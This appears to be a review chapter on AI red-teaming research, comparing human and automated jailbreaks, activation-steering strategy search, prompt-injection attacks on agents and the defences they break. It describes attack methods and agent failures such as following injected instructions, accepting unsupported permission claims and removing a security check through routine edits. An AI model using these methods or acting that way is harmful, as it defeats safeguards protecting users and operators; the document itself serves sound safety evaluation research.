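The instructions people write before a search starts influence how varied its attacks are. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They identified 13 ways in which the instructions or the exercises around them differed, including length, examples, definitions of harm and time limits. Some instructions covered any bad behaviour, while others named one risk and listed its subcategories. Instructions for people typically opened with a goal and often listed things not to do. Those for AI agents typically assigned a role and often stated that no ethical limits applied.

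The second part of the study was a simulation without human participants. Feffer and colleagues took five instruction texts from real exercises with human testers. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. For example, the least detailed version for physical harm named only that category, while the most detailed called for instructions for making a particular poison. One attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them with PAIR. With five target models, this made 22,500 attacks, and 20,812 of them produced usable results. The table shows how many succeeded.

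| Kind of harm | Category only | Subcategory | Specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions lowered success for two kinds of harm, but the most detailed instructions worked best for psychological harm. The experiment tested only one specific harm of each kind at the highest level of detail, so it can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the harm chosen.

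Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. It was higher for short (18.0%) and long (19.2%) instructions than for medium ones (14.9%). The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other features of those texts could explain the differences. The main patterns also appeared when a stronger model wrote the attacks.

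According to the study's statistical model, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions largely determine which risks an exercise covers, and that the exercise can't rule out harms that the instructions left out. This applies to free-form search even though an attacker model could in principle write about any harm. However, the simulation measured success rather than variety, and it doesn't show how human testers would respond to the same changes.

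### Searching activations for new strategies

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, looked for variety inside the attacker model. They argue that searches over text keep returning to a few strategies that already work, and so produce similar prompts. Their method generates new strategies in five steps:

1. A language model writes 100 jailbreak strategies, such as role play, and 100 paraphrases of each.
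2. For each strategy, gradient descent finds a steering vector that makes the attacker, Qwen3-4B, write that strategy when asked for any strategy.
3. Principal component analysis finds the main directions *c*ᵢ in which the 100 vectors vary, and the variance *λ*ᵢ along each.
4. The program creates a new vector, *μ* + Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, where *μ* is the average of the original vectors and each *w*ᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and variance *λ*ᵢ.
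5. The program adds this vector to the attacker's activations, and the attacker writes a new strategy in words.

A model trained with GRPO then writes a prompt from the strategy and a harmful request, and the target receives only that prompt. STAR avoids unrealizable failures because it changes the attacker's activations and not the target's. If a steering vector makes the attacker write nonsense, STAR at worst wastes a query.

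The average embedding distance between 500 STAR strategies was 0.51, compared with 0.32 for AutoDAN-Turbo, which accumulates strategies as text. STAR's lead was much smaller when Liu and colleagues divided the embedding space into a grid, where STAR's strategies occupied 17.8% of the cells and AutoDAN-Turbo's occupied 15.9%.

STAR also had a higher success rate, 77% versus 45% on Llama 2 7B and 89% versus 65% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates come from each method's five most effective strategies, while the variety figures describe all 500. With randomly chosen strategies, STAR's success rate was nearly the same on Llama 2 7B (75%) but fell to 76% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

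Another test compared strategies from three sources. The strategies Qwen3-4B wrote when simply prompted had an average distance of 0.16, compared with 0.35 for the original 100 and 0.50 for the new ones from the activation search. The original 100 also came from prompting a language model, so the variety that prompting alone produces can differ widely.

The range of strategies STAR can find depends on its starting strategies, because the new vectors can only combine directions in which the original vectors already differ. Reducing the starting strategies from 100 to 20 lowered the average distance from 0.50 to 0.18. Liu and colleagues also used GPTFuzzer to refine STAR's strategies by rewriting them as text. This raised the success rate but reduced the variety, much as reinforcement learning did in Tava's runs.

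### Varied attacks and varied failures

A search can produce many kinds of attack that all expose the same failure. In the test with fewer starting strategies, STAR's embedding distance fell by almost two-thirds, but its success rate on Llama 2 7B was 76%, compared with 77% for the full version.

A narrow search can also reveal more than a varied one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which an attacker had 150 attempts at each scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded in 40% of scenarios when it could choose its techniques, and in 64% when it was restricted to one that disguises hidden instructions as a new turn in the conversation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning attacker that settled on one precise string exploiting the details of one defence. Its output would score badly on any measure of variety, even though it had found the weakness that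 mattered for that defence.

Some researchers therefore measure the variety of failures separately. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires its search to produce varied prompts and to trigger failures in enough of six threat categories. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. If ten variants all work on the same 30 of 100 requests, their union coverage is 30%, while one variant that works on 60 requests scores 60%. Union coverage doesn't show whether those 60 successes share a cause.

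*ASPIRE* (2026) counts each combination of consequence, attack method and environment as a separate vulnerability. Damianakis and Psounis report that a search limited to refining promising attacks had a higher success rate than one limited to exploring new ones (45.5% versus 40.0%), but found 24 distinct vulnerabilities to the other's 81. Because the attack method is part of the definition, some of the 81 may be the same underlying failure reached by different methods.

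Variety matters more directly when developers train a model on the attacks. In another experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker to a model's adversarial training. These attacks clustered around two templates. After the training, a different family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

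## What human attackers and deployed systems reveal

Human attackers choose their own representation and can change it midway. A person can start with a role-play story, drop it after two refusals, and spread the request over several messages instead, while a program that searches over suffixes keeps doing so until its budget runs out. When people succeed where automated searches failed, they may have found vulnerabilities that the searches' representations couldn't express. Their success may also come from searching more cleverly or trying harder.

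### Human conversations against automated single prompts

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, made the first large comparison. They hired experienced testers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. The testers worked in a chat window and couldn't see the model's internals or probabilities. For each of 240 harmful requests from *HarmBench*, up to three testers worked separately, with up to 30 minutes each.

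The six automated attacks included GCG, PAIR and GPTFuzzer, and each sent only single messages. The four defences were circuit breakers, CYGNET, DERTA and LAT, and all of them protected versions of Llama 3 8B. Circuit breakers and CYGNET, a closed product, disrupt the model's activations when harmful content appears. DERTA trains the model to refuse even partway through a reply.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | People |
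|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (developers' tests) | 0% (developers' tests) | 70.4% |

The LAT model withstood most automated attacks, as it had in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests. Against those attacks it looked about as strong as circuit breakers, but people broke it far more often.

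The CYGNET row is a looser comparison because CYGNET's developers may have set the model up differently. They had also tried an embedding-space attack, which succeeded 7.9% of the time. People typing ordinary messages succeeded much more often, even though they could reach a smaller set of inputs.

The testers' comments show that they changed their approach. One tester had relied on a particular tactic against CYGNET, found that it almost never worked on the LAT model, and developed a different one.

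Lenient judging doesn't explain the gap, because two human reviewers, or one reviewer and the original tester, had to accept each human jailbreak, and GPT-4o then rejected another 6% to 12% of them. Unequal effort could explain part of the gap, because the automated attacks ran with default settings, while people could send as many messages as they liked within the time limit. In a separate test on a model that had unlearned dangerous biology, people beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 percentage points, but they spent 240 hours on 43 questions.

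### Separating turns from people

Li and colleagues' comparison changes both who writes the attack and whether it can take several messages. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on the *HarmBench* requests used more than one message, but this doesn't show that the extra messages were necessary.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested this by taking 537 of these conversations and combining the user's messages in each into a single prompt, using three fixed formats. The table shows the success rates.

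| Model | Original conversation | Single prompt, lowest and highest of three formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2%–85.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2%–88.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2%–63.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8%–88.8% |

The single prompts worked about as well as the conversations, so a search over single messages could have expressed many of these failures. If it didn't find them, that would be a search miss. However, Ha and colleagues didn't test the hardened models that the testers had attacked, so the proportion could differ for those models. On GPT-4o mini, the single prompts also led to a smaller share of answers with the highest possible harmfulness score, between 15.6% and 22.9% compared with 31.7% for the conversations. Tactics that build on the model's own refusal seemed to need a real conversation.

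*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compares the same attacks as single prompts and as conversations. On average, single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and conversations 24.1%, but the differences within individual models could be much larger. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in either form, 8.3% worked only as single prompts and 41.7% only as conversations, so testing with single prompts alone would have missed many failures. On GPT-3.5, it would have missed none, because every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt.

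*MultiBreak* (2026) reports a larger gain, with six-turn conversations raising success rates by up to 44.8% in the harm categories that were hardest to attack with single prompts. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-prompt rates exaggerates the gain, since some of those rates will have been low by chance. The single prompts also came from a different attack method.

Automated attacks can also hold conversations, and *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five that do. Their ranking changed substantially once they all had the same number of turns, retries and strategies, and changed again with the choice of judge. With those fixed, the way an attack writes its prompts made the most difference. Zhang and colleagues combined parts of two of the attacks into a new one that beat both on 19 of 21 models. An automated search given several turns might therefore have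 closed some of the gap that Li and colleagues measured.

### Learning from earlier attempts

An attacker can also learn over many attempts without having a long conversation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests this in 21 scenarios. In each, a defending model does a job such as reviewing code or answering support tickets, and an attacking model controls one piece of the text the defender reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles.

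As in PAIR, the attacker could see the results of its earlier attempts, while the defender started afresh each time. The attacker had up to 15 rounds.

| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Success was still rising at round 15. More rounds also give attackers more chances to succeed by luck, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios with the same limit of 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 runs when they could see their history and in none when they couldn't, so the improvement came mostly from learning.

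In another control, the defender had access to the earlier rounds, as it would in a continuing conversation. This lowered the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. The rate fell to 14.8% when the researchers also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation. A long conversation can therefore help the defender, perhaps because its context includes the failed attempts.

Jain and colleagues also report that pooling the three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone. But pooling used three times the budget, and the pooled counts equal the total number of successes, so no two successes used the same text. The best attacker might have found just as many with the same budget. Another reason they give for keeping human testers is that attacking models refuse to write some attacks that people would try.

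### Twelve defences and three kinds of automated attack

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences for *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They adapted their attacks to each defence and gave them large budgets. For each defence they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work:

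- Gradients: They ran GCG only against RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt. It succeeded 96% of the time.
- Reinforcement learning: A trained attacker model reached 98% against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. It also succeeded in every test against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in data, and against Data Sentinel, which checks whether an input has changed the model's task.
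- Evolutionary search: A language model rewrote earlier attempts, and an archive like Rainbow Teaming's kept the best. The researchers used this free-form search against the other eight defences, all of which protect agents from prompt injection. One of the eight, MetaSecAlign, is a specially trained model, and the search succeeded against it 96% of the time.

The table shows results for the seven defences that testers can add to any model. The fixed attack is one standard injection template.

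| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
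| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A tester with only the fixed template would have found no failures in GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. For some defences, the search's success depended heavily on what the attacking model knew. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with it. It could write the same texts in both cases, so the difference is a search miss.

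The three kinds of attack can't be ranked from these results, because only RPO was tested against more than one of them. The researchers still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching over text.

### What the human contest added

For the same study, more than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for an AI agent to encounter in a tool's output, trying to make the agent carry out an attacker's task. In 29 cases, people and the evolutionary search attacked the same combination of task, model and defence.

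At least one person succeeded in all 29 cases, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). Both could insert any text in the same place, so the search could have expressed attacks that worked in the other nine. This comparison isolates the difference between people and programs better than Li and colleagues' does, because both sides used the same representation. It shows that people succeeded in more cases, but not that they used ideas a program couldn't express.

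The human success rate of 100% also combines attempts by up to several hundred people per case, whereas the search ran once, with up to 800 queries. If a search succeeds in one run out of five on a hard case, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of at least one success. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

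Most individual submissions failed. With MELON in place, between 0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model. For five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it. A filter that blocks suspicious text shouldn't make an attack easier, so these rates probably reflect who took part and how much they had practised.

### Failures that a single prompt leaves out

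A search over single prompts can't express every failure that an attacker could cause in a deployed system. In a conversation, the model's reply at turn *t* is

*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁)

where *q*ₜ is the user's latest message and *H*ₜ₋₁ contains all the earlier messages and replies. A single-prompt search always starts with an empty history. It can write an imaginary conversation into its prompt, but a chat service can mark the model's real replies with special tokens that users can't enter. If a failure occurs only after the model has really given a certain reply, a single-prompt search has a structural miss.

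Prompt injections reach an agent through web pages, files and tool results, so a search that varies only the user's message can't express them.

Other failures depend on what the agent has already done. For example, a file it changed early in a task could make a later action dangerous. Tarun, Mandal and colleagues warn in *Helpful to a Fault* that single-message tests measure immediate refusal and miss harmful goals split into harmless-looking steps. To catch these failures, the judge needs to see the whole sequence of actions and the final state of the files, because the last reply may look normal.

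In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for failures of this kind. They tested Claude Code and Codex, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that edit files and run commands. Before each attack, a team of AI agents wrote down why it should work and what result would refute that explanation. The team then ran the attack in an isolated environment, either through the user's messages or through content that the tested agent read. It kept an explanation only after confirming it repeatedly.

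The search produced 117 such explanations, which Mao and colleagues sorted into eight families. The largest, with 29, covers agents that accept an unsupported claim of permission. Another 23 explanations concern harm split across steps, such as a series of routine edits that together remove a security check. With one attempt at each new task, attacks based on the explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods. Success rates averaged 75% to 77% on a set of conversations with the user and 20% to 25% on a set of injections through outside content.

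An automated search can therefore find failures spread over turns, documents and actions if its representation includes those elements. But Mao and colleagues ran both agents, Claude Code and Codex, on models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, so their rates don't describe Claude Code with Anthropic's models or Codex with OpenAI's.

### Selected testers, changing systems and unpublished failures

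The failures that human testers miss depend partly on who the testers are. Li and colleagues' testers were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada, so they were poorly placed to find failures in other languages. They also had no technical training in biosecurity and found it difficult to work with questions about the biology that the model had been trained to unlearn. Instructions may also narrow what people look for, as they did for the attacker model in Feffer and colleagues' simulation.

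Prize rules have a similar effect. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* gave more points for shorter attacks, which rewarded people for trimming an attack that already worked. Contests can still collect far more attempts than a hired team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1.8 million prompt injection attacks in one month against agents built on 22 models. NIST values such contests because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to their targets.

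A reported success rate also describes a system as it was when tested. Li and colleagues tested CYGNET over 12 days in 2024, and its developer could have changed it afterwards. Mao and colleagues wrote patches for the weaknesses they had found, which lowered the success rate on one set of tasks by 41 percentage points. Even against the same model, a successful attack may not work again. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks three times each. The sequences succeeded in 67% of trials against the original model and 12% of trials against the other two.

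Li and colleagues' public collection contains 537 human jailbreaks, but their success rates imply about 685 on the *HarmBench* requests alone. They removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and computer security because the details could be dangerous. Anyone who trains an automated attacker on the collection will therefore have fewer examples in the areas where a missed failure could do the most harm.
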